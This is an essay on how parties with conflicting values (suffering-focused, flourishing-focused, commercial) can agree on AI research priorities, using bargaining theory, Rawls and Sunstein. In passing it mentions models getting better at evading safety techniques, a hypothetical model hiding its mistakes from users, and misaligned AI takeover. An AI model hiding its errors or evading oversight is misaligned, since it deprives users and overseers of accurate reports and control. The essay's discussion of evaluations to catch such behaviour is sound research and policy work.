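# Finding AI research priorities that actors with conflicting values can all endorse

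## The parties, their aims and what it means to endorse a priority

AI research priorities are decisions about which lines of work on artificial intelligence get money, staff and computing power first. Governments make them when they award grants, companies when they assign engineers, and charities when they choose whom to fund. These bodies disagree about what the research is for. Some people want above all to prevent suffering, others want to secure a large and flourishing future, and companies that sell AI have to earn money from it. Yet the results affect everyone, because methods spread between laboratories and everyone lives with the same pace of AI progress. Whether these parties can still support the same priorities is a question for moral philosophy and for bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties with different interests reach agreements and divide the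 gains.

A party can endorse a priority without ranking it first. A company may prefer ten other projects to a new safety test and still endorse the test. The party need only expect that, by its own standard, things will go better with the research, or with a package of research that includes it, than without.

### What each party wants from AI research

A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, priority over creating good things. People who hold such a view can value happiness as much as anyone, but they doubt that adding more happy beings could make up for leaving others in agony. Many are also longtermists, who give great weight to how present choices affect the far future, and their chief worry is *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, two powerful AI systems in conflict might carry out threats against whatever the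 other cares about, or AI systems might run enormous numbers of programs that can feel, with nobody checking how those programs fare.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* shows fairly well what this party now wants from AI research. The group, which exists to reduce s-risks, studies how language models come to adopt malicious personas. It also works on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should make a breakdown less disastrous without making either side worse off, and has begun drafting policies on them to propose to AI companies. It needs those companies because, according to its *2025 Plans*, many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on the wider AI safety community, the leading laboratories and government safety institutes.

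A *flourishing-focused view* is a longtermist view that gives most weight to securing a large and good future. *Introducing Better Futures*, an essay from the research group Forethought, divides that aim in two. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation can expect a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Raising the quality of surviving futures to the maximum would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. This calculation compares the size of the two problems but not how hard each is to solve, and the essay acknowledges that Flourishing is probably less tractable.

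Holders of this view want AI research to help prevent a takeover by misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend), keep a small group of humans from seizing control, and build AI with good, reflective values. They don't need a detailed plan for an ideal society. Forethought argues for reaching a state from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, on the assumption that we have almost no idea today what those are.

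A *commercial actor* is a company whose choice of research is constrained by revenue, investors and competition, whatever its staff believe. It can still have aims besides profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, as is its rival OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before it first sells stock to the public, describes a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is hard to say in advance how firmly the last of these would hold against the first. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes when public benefit gets costly. A trust with no financial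 stake can elect directors, but the law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that it cannot decide what they or the managers do from day to day.

In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company therefore shares some fears with people who hold either of the two moral views, but its position differs from theirs. As the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it won't slow down unless the industry does. Even a company that sincerely fears the technology could lose by being the only one to hold back.

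Governments are also parties with their own aims. In February 2026 President Trump directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to allow their use for all lawful purposes, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. A government with this power over a supplier can change how much that supplier benefits from any research agreement.

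Members of the public are involved as customers, as voters and as people an accident would harm. Forethought judges that most people care much more about avoiding a catastrophe in the near term than about how well the distant future goes. If that's right, the public would support research that makes AI safer soon more strongly than research whose benefits lie centuries off.

### Speeding up, holding back and the default

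Most of these parties want some AI research to happen sooner and some later. *Differential technology development* means pursuing this deliberately, by speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he argued that a ban on a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably fail, but that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons.

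The working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) sorts the technologies worth advancing into defensive, safety and substitute technologies, with low-emission energy as the precedent. This approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and be able to change its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) concludes that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim that is probably justified.

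The principle also doesn't specify which risks it covers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) quotes a definition much like the one above, and its author says he would personally replace "risk" with "suffering". A reader focused on flourishing thinks first of extinction or a lost future, and a company's lawyers may think of liability. All of them can endorse the principle and still list different priorities.

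A list makes a party better off if it improves on the *default*, which is what that party expects to happen without an agreement (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). For a company, the default includes rivals continuing their work. A promise to do research that would have happened anyway therefore gives the other parties nothing. Because the default is an expectation, two parties can disagree about it, so one may consider a proposal generous while the other thinks it offers nothing new.

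A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standard and none worse off. Giving every party more means to pursue its goals can still leave one of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the example of two Stone Age tribes, one that wants the Earth left untouched and one that wants to develop it. Making both tribes wiser would help each pursue its goals, but the first tribe may end up worse off by its own standard, because it had been getting its way only while nobody knew how to develop anything. The essay adds that wiser tribes might also agree to modest development with some land protected, which would leave both better off. AI research raises the same worry, since a more capable technology helps people carry out aims that others oppose.

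### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument, the methods of science can normally settle a disagreement in belief, and settling it may help resolve a disagreement in attitude. But two people can agree on every fact and still want different things.

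The parties disagree about AI research partly because of their values and partly because of their beliefs. A Forethought author, by a personal estimate, gives bads such as suffering four to ten times the weight of comparable goods, which is some way towards a suffering-focused view. The author still suspects that making good futures better deserves priority over work on s-risks, partly because bads seem likely to be rarer than missed goods and partly because s-risks seem hard to reduce. Both reasons are beliefs, so good evidence that some line of research reliably lowers s-risks could change this ranking without changing anyone's values. But someone who holds that no number of happy lives can make up for one life of torture has no reason to change position because of a forecast of how many happy lives the future will contain.

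Even when evidence can settle a factual disagreement, it may not do so in time. The 22 forecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century, and most of the answer will arrive too late to inform anyone's research budget. In 2022 the institute convened 169 people to forecast long-term risks, and by mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had done about equally well overall on those questions, so the results gave little guidance on which group to believe about the rest.

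### Four routes to a shared priority

Parties can most easily endorse the same priority when it serves a goal they already share. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, argues that suffering-focused and flourishing-focused longtermists both want to avoid large-scale conflict, prevent a lasting totalitarian regime, and examine powerful technologies before rushing to build them. Where parties share a goal, they need to do little more than find each other and divide the work.

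Parties can also make the same choice for different reasons. A company might pay for tests that catch deceptive models because deception would drive away customers, while a suffering-focused donor might pay for the same tests because a malicious model could cause suffering on a vast scale. Neither has to adopt the other's reason, but they do have to agree on the tests' design, and their different reasons can lead them to prefer different designs.

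In an exchange, a party supports something it would not choose, or gives up something it wants, because another party does the same for it. This works when each party values what it receives more than what it gives up. It also requires trust, or some way to check that each party keeps its side of the deal, because the party that delivers second has a motive to back out.

In a bargained package, the parties agree on a whole research programme at once. Each party judges whether the package as a whole is better than the default, rather than matching individual concessions against each other. Usually many packages pass that test and favour different parties, so the negotiators also need a rule for choosing among them.

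### A running example

The table below uses invented numbers to show how much each party would gain or lose, relative to its default, if a given line of research went ahead. If two lines go ahead, a party's total is the sum of its two entries. The effects of real research don't always add up this simply (better tests might let a company release new models sooner, for instance), but assuming they do makes the reasoning easier to follow.

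| Research priority | Suffering-focused party | Flourishing-focused party | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation tools | +2 | +4 | +3 |
| Preventing conflict between AI systems | +6 | +1 | −1 |
| AI for biodefence | −2 | +6 | +2 |
| Faster general capability | −3 | −4 | +8 |

Evaluation tools measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They give the suffering-focused party a chance to catch malicious personas early, and they give the flourishing-focused party warning of a system that might escape human control. The company has its own reason to want better tools. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, as Nolan reported.

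Preventing conflict between AI systems matters most to the suffering-focused party, which considers a conflict in which powerful systems use threats against each other to be among the worst possible outcomes. Baumann notes that conflict also raises the risk of extinction and collapse, so the flourishing-focused party benefits from preventing it too. That benefit is small in this example because the party thinks other ways of losing a good future are more likely. The company gives up researchers' time and accepts limits on how its systems negotiate, for a benefit that no customer is paying for yet.

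AI for biodefence means using AI to detect dangerous pathogens and to design vaccines and treatments. A flourishing-focused party rates this work +6 because it expects the work to reduce extinction risk directly. The rating depends on the assumption that the future is worth having on average. Kruus challenges this assumption in *Axiological Cluelessness*, arguing that we may not know whether it is true. The company can sell the products and has an interest in defences against misuse of its own models.

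The −2 for the suffering-focused party assumes that the suffering biodefence prevents by stopping pandemics is outweighed by the risk that humanity survives, settles space and spreads suffering there. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay makes this kind of argument about disaster shelters, which raise the odds of space settlement without making humane values more likely to guide it. Many people with suffering-focused views would not count biodefence as a loss. Baumann observes that work against pandemics may make world politics more stable, and human survival could reduce suffering if an alien civilisation with worse values would otherwise settle the same space. One can also put suffering first and still value humanity's survival for its own sake. Someone persuaded by any of these points might write 0 or +1. A negative score does not commit anyone to obstructing vaccines.

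Faster general capability means making AI systems better at all kinds of tasks sooner. The company's +8 reflects sales and its fear of falling behind. The suffering-focused party objects to the speed because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues, developers in a race are less likely to build in protections for programs that might suffer. The flourishing-focused party loses time to make AI safe and to settle who will control it, and reaching prosperity a few years earlier does little to make up for that when the whole long-run future is at stake.

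Each party measures in its own units, so entries can be compared down a column but not compared or added across a row. The suffering-focused party values preventing AI conflict three times as much as evaluation tools, but its +6 cannot be compared with the company's +8. Multiplying the company's whole column by a hundred would change nothing. The sign of an entry is also meaningful, because zero is always that party's default.

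If each priority in the table is considered separately, evaluation tools are the only one that all three parties can endorse. They benefit every party, and each party ranks them second. Preventing conflict leaves the company worse off by 1, biodefence leaves the suffering-focused party worse off by 2, and faster capability leaves the two parties representing moral views worse off.

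## Where suffering-focused and flourishing-focused goals coincide and where they part

In the running example, the suffering-focused and flourishing-focused parties agree on the sign of three of the four entries and disagree only on biodefence. Baumann thinks the real groups also have a great deal in common, but mostly discuss their differences.

His argument applies if civilisation survives. Both groups then want the long-term future to go better, which depends on the values of the people in charge, how much they fight, whether anyone looks ahead, and how well political institutions work. Improving any of these should make the future better by both standards, so both groups have reason to work for it.

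The condition sets aside the question of extinction, but the two groups may still rank the remaining futures differently. In a civilisation spread across many galaxies, 99 people out of 100 might lead wonderful lives while the hundredth lives in agony. Someone with a flourishing-focused view may rank this future near the top. Someone with a suffering-focused view may think it worse than Earth today, because it contains far more beings in agony. The two groups agree most about what to avoid and what to repair. Both would rank a galactic tyranny below this civilisation, and both would prefer the same civilisation without the agony.

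### Whether the shared aims mean the same to both

Baumann defines better values as impartial altruism, concern for all sentient beings (including animals and possibly digital minds), and consideration for future individuals. Few people hold all of these values, so a campaign for them could make a lot of progress before the two groups disagreed about it. But the values only concern whose welfare counts, not how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering, or whether any amount could. Someone who adopts all of them could join either group, and might even want to create trillions of happy digital minds at some risk that a few million of them suffer. A suffering-focused campaigner can still reasonably prefer that person to someone who creates digital minds and doesn't care how they fare.

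The case for avoiding conflict is stronger, and later work from the flourishing-focused side has added to it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers threats against what another party values. In one example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, the world is probably worse by his standard than if Alice had never existed. If future actors spent even a small fraction of their resources on carrying out such threats, most of the future's value could be lost on any view that gives bads much more weight than goods. The same is true if bads take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would compensate for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats deserves serious effort even if it means some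 sacrifice, though they say they haven't studied the subject closely. If they are right, the flourishing-focused party's +1 for preventing AI conflict is too low.

Foresight is harder to define. Baumann wants moral reflection to guide the future rather than blind economic forces or Darwinian competition, and he lists imprudent space colonisation among the technologies to examine first. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future. It also warns that people may take the sceptical arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent flourishing in space. Both sides can claim to be prudent, but because one fears leaving too early and the other fears never leaving, agreeing to "look before we leap" would not settle how long to examine the risks first.

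People who hope for a great future also disagree about what it should look like. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe, but they may have little else in common.

The two groups probably agree most firmly on political institutions, because a permanent global dictatorship would be terrible on nearly any set of values. Baumann adds that malevolent leaders make the danger worse, and admits that it isn't clear how much anyone can do about it. Longtermists have since moved closer to his view. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a shift in attention from extinction towards extreme concentration of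 power. In a comment on the essay, MacAskill reports a survey he ran at a summit on existential security in February 2026. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the ranking is weak evidence at best.

Hutchinson isn't sure the shift is justified. Some of the reasons she lists are sound: alignment looks more promising than it did, and American government looks less healthy. But she also suspects that people emphasise concentration of power partly because it unites a larger coalition than extinction does. This worry matters for anyone looking for common ground, because a cause that everybody can support is pleasant to work on, and that can make it seem more important than it is.

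A majority and a minority can also disagree about what makes institutions good. Forethought notes that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that only a minority values. A majority could also permit things that people with suffering-focused views want prevented. These people therefore have reason to want firm limits on what any government or company may do to sentient beings, in addition to fair elections.

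### How far reflection brings values together

If careful reflection led everyone to the same values, the remaining differences would matter less, because both groups could agree to secure time for reflection and accept the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little of this reflection so far, so values that seem close now could still end up far apart.

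Much of today's agreement arguably concerns goods that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied preferences both want to cure malaria. But with enough technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a poor sort of life.

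They then argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them alien and may decline to act on them or even to learn them. If there are none, each person reflects from a different starting point and judges arguments by different standards, so it would be surprising if they all reached the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, who seek the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The exchange rate between happiness and suffering is also an open question, and it separates the suffering-focused group from the flourishing-focused one.

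Better advice from AI could correct factual mistakes and plain errors of reasoning, which would resolve some moral disagreement. But many people may choose AI advisers that take their existing outlook for granted, much as politicians do with human advisers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value humanity possibly could. This is a better argument against full agreement than against partial agreement, and two groups choosing research priorities for the next few years need to agree on far less. While working on the subject, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of a future in which humanity survives from below 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%, partly because people with different values can still trade.

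A later essay, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), explains how people could gain greatly by cooperating on a good that each values only slightly. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times more about a private project, such as running simulations of themselves, than about a good that everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Acting separately, they all spend everything on private projects. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. The essay warns that what people agree on could be bad or worthless.

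The example assumes that everyone places at least some value on the shared good. Some people with suffering-focused views place no value on creating new happy beings, so the bargain would offer them nothing. Preventing extreme suffering is a better candidate for the shared good, since hardly anyone with a flourishing-focused view is indifferent to torture.

### The dispute over extinction

Baumann traces much of the tension between the groups to *pure* extinction risk reduction, which means making survival more likely without changing anything else about the future. On most flourishing-focused views, extinction would mean losing nearly everything that matters. On a suffering-focused view, it would be a catastrophe for everyone alive but would also prevent humanity's descendants from spreading suffering into space.

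The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70% that human colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it reduces. This figure ignores happiness and any reasons to compromise with other people's values. It is also a guess only about whether suffering would rise or fall, not by how much. If colonisation added one unit of suffering in the bad 70% of cases and removed three units in the good 30%, it would reduce suffering on average (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7). But numbers like these are plausible only if there is a lot of suffering in space for humans to relieve.

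*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, gives several reasons for preventing extinction that a suffering-focused reader could accept. One is that others may colonise space if humanity dies out. Another animal species could build a civilisation on Earth, or an uncontrolled AI that humanity had created could spread into space, and either might behave worse than our descendants would.

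Some people with suffering-focused goals give little weight to the popular argument that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether settling space is a good idea. Descendants wise enough to decide well would probably not spread much suffering anyway, so the concern is futures in which space is settled without anyone first deciding whether it should be.

Baumann's qualifications narrow the dispute. He notes that work to avert extinction has side benefits for political stability, and that alien settlers might be worse than humans. He stresses that many value systems, though not every suffering-focused view, share an interest in averting extinction, and that he doesn't consider such work uncooperative. Real projects also seldom affect only the odds of survival. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely, for example, changes the world that survives.

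The dispute may matter even less for AI than for other dangers. In his comment on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill argues that AI safety is about who guides the future, because AI systems that took control from humanity would still spread to the stars, whether or not any humans remained. He gives a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever doing so, and a more than 50% chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. If he is right, a suffering-focused person can't assume that an AI takeover would leave the universe empty. Like a flourishing-focused person, they have to compare expansion under human guidance with expansion under an AI's.

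These are quick estimates in a comment thread, and other readers challenged them. One asked whether MacAskill had allowed for the possibility that mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) would arrive before advanced AI. His low figure also depends on the belief that if a pandemic wiped out humanity, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable.

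That belief affects both moral parties' scores for biodefence. If another civilisation would eventually take our place, preventing a deadly pandemic does less to secure a great future, so the flourishing-focused party's +6 is too high. It also does less to bring about space settlement, so the suffering-focused party's −2 should move towards zero, or become positive if the replacement would be crueller. The two parties could narrow their sharpest disagreement in the table by learning more about evolution.

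Many people who want a flourishing future doubt that preventing extinction should come first. In March 2025 the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether extra effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. People who choose the second option share the common ground that Baumann describes.

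### More resources for everyone can still leave some worse off

Most of what Baumann recommends would make society wiser or better at solving problems. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on differential intellectual progress, mostly agrees that such changes are good for everybody. But he distinguishes changes that are positive-sum in resources, which give every party more means to pursue its goals, from changes that are positive-sum in utility, which leave every party better off by its own standard.

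In Tomasik's Stone Age example, one tribe wants the Earth untouched and another wants development. The first tribe can lose from the spread of wisdom even if it gains more wisdom than the second. Tomasik replies that wisdom also helps the tribes compromise, where less wise tribes might have gone to war. His reply can be illustrated with invented scores, in which each tribe gives 10 to its ideal outcome and 0 to its rival's. In a war, each tribe has an even chance of getting its way, and the fighting lowers each tribe's score by 2 points.

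| Situation | Preservationists | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows how to develop the land | 10 | 0 |
| Development is possible and the tribes fight over it | 3 | 3 |
| Development is possible and they agree to protect part of the land | 6 | 7 |

If the technology is coming anyway, wisdom raises the preservationists' score from 3 to 6, so they should welcome it. But if wisdom brings the technology, their score falls from 10 to 6, even with a good compromise. Tomasik's reply therefore holds only if the dangerous technology would arrive regardless. That is a fair assumption for AI in general today, but it may not be for a particular line of research that nobody else is pursuing.

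His other case concerns disaster shelters, which would help civilisation to recover after a near-extinction catastrophe. Suppose 10 people work for shelters, 1 works against them, and progress depends on the difference, which is 9. If education increases the number of active people a hundredfold without changing the proportions, 1,000 people work for shelters and 100 against, and the difference is 900. The opponents have gained 99 people, but the progress they oppose has also grown a hundredfold.

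Education would not have changed the result of a vote between the two sides, because an election depends on proportions. Building shelters depends instead on how many people turn up to build them. AI research is more like building shelters, because ten times as many capable researchers will produce more of whatever most of them want, regardless of what share dissents. The model assumes that the 100 opponents can do nothing better than obstruct the 1,000 builders, but they might achieve more by asking the builders to include safeguards against cruelty in their recovery plans.

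Tomasik treats the shelters as an exception and hopes there aren't many others. His optimism depends on his stated assumption that most of what people do with greater wisdom will be good for both those who want more happiness and those who want less suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect more exceptions as technology improves, because greater power lets people pursue the particular things they disagree about.

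*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that people have less reason to be greedy or to fight when they expect AI to make resources far more plentiful, even though a larger share for one party still means a smaller share for another. This is persuasive for parties that mainly want resources for their own use, since a small share of a huge total can still satisfy them. But a person who wants to prevent suffering also cares about what others do with their shares. If everyone becomes a hundred times richer, careless or cruel people can cause a hundred times as much suffering, even though that person also has a hundred times as much to spend on preventing it.

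### Asking what each party will do with a new ability

Before endorsing a line of research, then, a party should ask whether it will gain a new ability, but also what every other party will do with the same ability, how many other parties there are, and whether they would have got it anyway. It can then compare the likely results with its own default.

Better forecasts help anyone who wants to avoid a disaster, and Tomasik's essay quotes a proposal to use forecasting tournaments to improve how institutions respond to AI. But better forecasting would also indirectly speed up technology, which Tomasik thinks is probably harmful on balance, and armed forces might use better forecasts in ways that accelerate an arms race. He is less sure of the value of forecasting research to people with suffering-focused views than of work that encourages compassion and tolerance. Forecasting tools designed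 for regulators and safety researchers would probably suit people with either set of goals better than tools sold to everyone.

AI systems that help people reason about ethics raise a similar question about who will use them. If the developers racing ahead ignored these tools while everyone else slowed down to reflect, the more reflective groups would fall behind. Tomasik makes this point about reflection in general, and wants the habit to spread to all parties in all countries. Suffering-focused and flourishing-focused actors should therefore both care a good deal about whether AI companies would use these tools in their own decisions.

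The results are most mixed for research that would let AI systems make binding commitments. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, so that parties who don't trust each other could still trade. But Alice's threat against Bob's animals also works only if she can commit to carrying it out. A method that makes every commitment more credible helps both honest traders and extortionists. The suffering-focused party has the most to lose if a threat is carried out, so it might reasonably score such a method below zero. Both parties could give a high score to a method that made promises, but not threats, more credible.

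## Supporting the same priority for different reasons

All three parties in the running example gain from better evaluation tools, but each wants them for its own purposes. Political philosophers have long studied agreements that people support for different reasons, mostly in the context of religion and the state, and have mainly asked what makes such agreements last.

### Three kinds of agreement

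In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls argues that a democracy whose citizens will never agree about religion or morality can stay united if they share a political conception of justice. This is a set of moral principles for society's main institutions that doesn't depend on any one religion or philosophy. An *overlapping consensus* exists when people with opposing doctrines all support such a conception, each for moral reasons found within their own doctrine.

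In Rawls's example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because of a doctrine of free faith. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because of a philosophy that prizes autonomy or individuality. A third person, who has no complete philosophy, thinks the political values behind these liberties normally outweigh any values that conflict with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* adds the real case of the Second Vatican Council, which declared in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom and based that right on human dignity as known through revelation and reason.

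Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, which he compares to a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty only as long as doing so serves its interests. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could tolerate each other only on these terms. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other. Rawls therefore tests an agreement by asking whether each party would still support it after becoming the strongest.

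*Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), describes a different way to agree. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people settle on a particular outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it, but leave the fundamental principle open. Judges may agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about what justice ultimately requires. If people can't agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic discussion. They open with Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends".

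Rawls's distinction is about why people keep an agreement, while Sunstein's idea is about how much of their reasoning they have to share. An agreement can therefore be both incompletely theorized and a modus vivendi.

### A shared programme of AI evaluations

Suppose the three parties jointly pay outside examiners to test each of the company's new models before release and publish the results. The company's +3 might be the sum of 1 for the tests' usefulness to its engineers, 4 for the confidence of customers and regulators, and −2 for the drawbacks of letting outsiders in.

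Now suppose the company grows so powerful that customers have no alternative and regulators no longer dare to challenge it. It doesn't need their confidence any more, so its score for the shared programme falls to −1, while its score for running the same tests privately stays at +1. If the agreement was a modus vivendi, the company stops admitting the examiners.

A company that was part of an overlapping consensus would let the examiners stay. But a company that only wants to keep its customers and avoid objections from regulators isn't part of one, because its reasons aren't moral. Anthropic's legal duty to consider the people its conduct affects could give it a moral reason. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic lets the examiners stay for that reason or for the commercial one until the two conflict.

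Moral motives may not be enough either. The suffering-focused party supports the programme as a means of preventing suffering. If it controlled the whole budget, it might drop the tests for systems that could escape control and fund only the work on malicious personas. Rawls similarly worried that utilitarians might find that restricting some people's liberty was the best way to maximise welfare. He hoped they could still support a just constitution indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare. A donor with either moral view could likewise keep paying for the other side's tests as a policy, because a habit of dropping partners whenever possible would soon leave the donor without any.

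The parties would come closer to Rawls's idea if they agreed on a moral principle as well as a list of tests. They might agree that nobody may release a powerful AI system before someone independent has examined it. One party could believe this because the beings who would suffer can't protect themselves, and another because no company has the right to gamble with everyone's future. The company's directors could believe they owe such an examination to the people their products affect. Each party could still hold this principle after becoming the strongest.

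A bad test result also strains the agreement. Suppose the examiners find that the newest model hides its mistakes from users, and the delay needed to fix this takes 5 from the company's original +3, leaving −2. In a modus vivendi the company will want to leave, though it may stay if leaving right after a bad result would alarm customers and harm it even more. Rawls includes a reputation for honouring treaties among the interests that lead a state to keep one, so a modus vivendi can survive some bad results. In an overlapping consensus the company would normally accept the delay, as long as it could expect its rivals to do their part too.

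Parties to an incompletely theorized agreement can act on a result they foresaw without discussing what the tests are ultimately for. For example, they may have agreed to hold back any model that hides its mistakes in more than 1 of 1,000 trials. But the examiners might find something that no rule covers, such as a model that shows signs of distress during certain tasks. The suffering-focused party may then want to stop the release, while the company objects that distress was never part of the programme. Because they share no principle that could settle the dispute, they must negotiate again, and a party that has grown stronger since the first negotiation will probably get more of what it wants.

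Good results can also have drawbacks. If a model passes every test and the company therefore releases it months earlier, the suffering-focused party loses some of what it gained from the programme, because it scores faster capability progress at −3.

The parties also need to agree on how to interpret the test results. Rawls calls an agreement on justice "worthless" without shared rules for assessing evidence, and an agreement on testing has the same weakness. For example, the parties could agree to test for malicious personas but disagree about whether a model has one if it plays a murderer in a detective story at a user's request. Rawls would limit public argument to common sense and uncontroversial science, partly because people who stand to lose from a long, speculative calculation will distrust whoever presents it. A company would probably distrust anyone who asked it to delay a product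 for the sake of trillions of digital minds, so the moral parties would do better to argue from what the examiners saw the model do.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus. After the Reformation, people first accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. But most people hold their doctrines loosely, so they can come to value an arrangement without working out how it fits with everything else they believe. Trust grows as each side sees the other keep to the terms. If someone later notices that the arrangement conflicts with their doctrine, they may revise the doctrine. A company's engineers could come to value an evaluation programme in the same way. However, Rawls expected the change to take generations, and a company can replace its managers or its strategy within a year.

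Rawls may also have underrated how well self-interest can support cooperation. In his account, merely rational people pursue only their own advantage, so they have no motive for restraint or cooperation. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, proposes revising that account. If self-interested parties can learn to moderate their demands, a programme that includes companies could last even if the companies never come to support it for moral reasons.

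### How these ideas reached AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) brought overlapping consensus into the debate about which values AI systems should follow. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the one true moral theory and build it into machines. He looks for such principles partly in an overlapping consensus, with human rights as a candidate. The paper is about how AI systems should behave, and people could agree on that while still disagreeing about which research to fund.

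*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, comes closer to research priorities. It addresses a split between people who work on the harms AI does now and people who worry about far more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas propose that the two camps make incompletely theorized agreements on particular policies while keeping their different outlooks. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about losing control of AI could both support independent audits. These camps disagree largely about which dangers are most urgent, whereas the suffering-focused and flourishing-focused parties also disagree about what is good. Such agreements should still work for those parties, because Sunstein designed the idea for disagreements of principle.

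More recently, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues have doubted that consensus is the right aim. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), they reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would all arrive at one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt this assumption. Leibo and colleagues propose treating lasting disagreement as normal and managing it by fitting an AI system's behaviour to its context, letting communities customise it, adapting it continually and dividing authority among many centres. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) contrasts the compromise, toleration or decentralisation that results from this approach with consensus and obedience.

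In research, this approach would let each party fund its own projects without asking the others. That works for evaluation tools, since a second set of tests does no harm to the first, but not for how fast general capabilities advance, because no community can choose a slower pace for itself.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when people disagree about what is right, the rational response is to become less certain. Rawls does not require this, because he wants people to be able to join an agreement while remaining convinced that their own doctrine is true. His approach requires less of the parties to a research programme, since someone who is sure that no amount of happiness makes up for torture can support shared evaluations without first admitting that they might be wrong.

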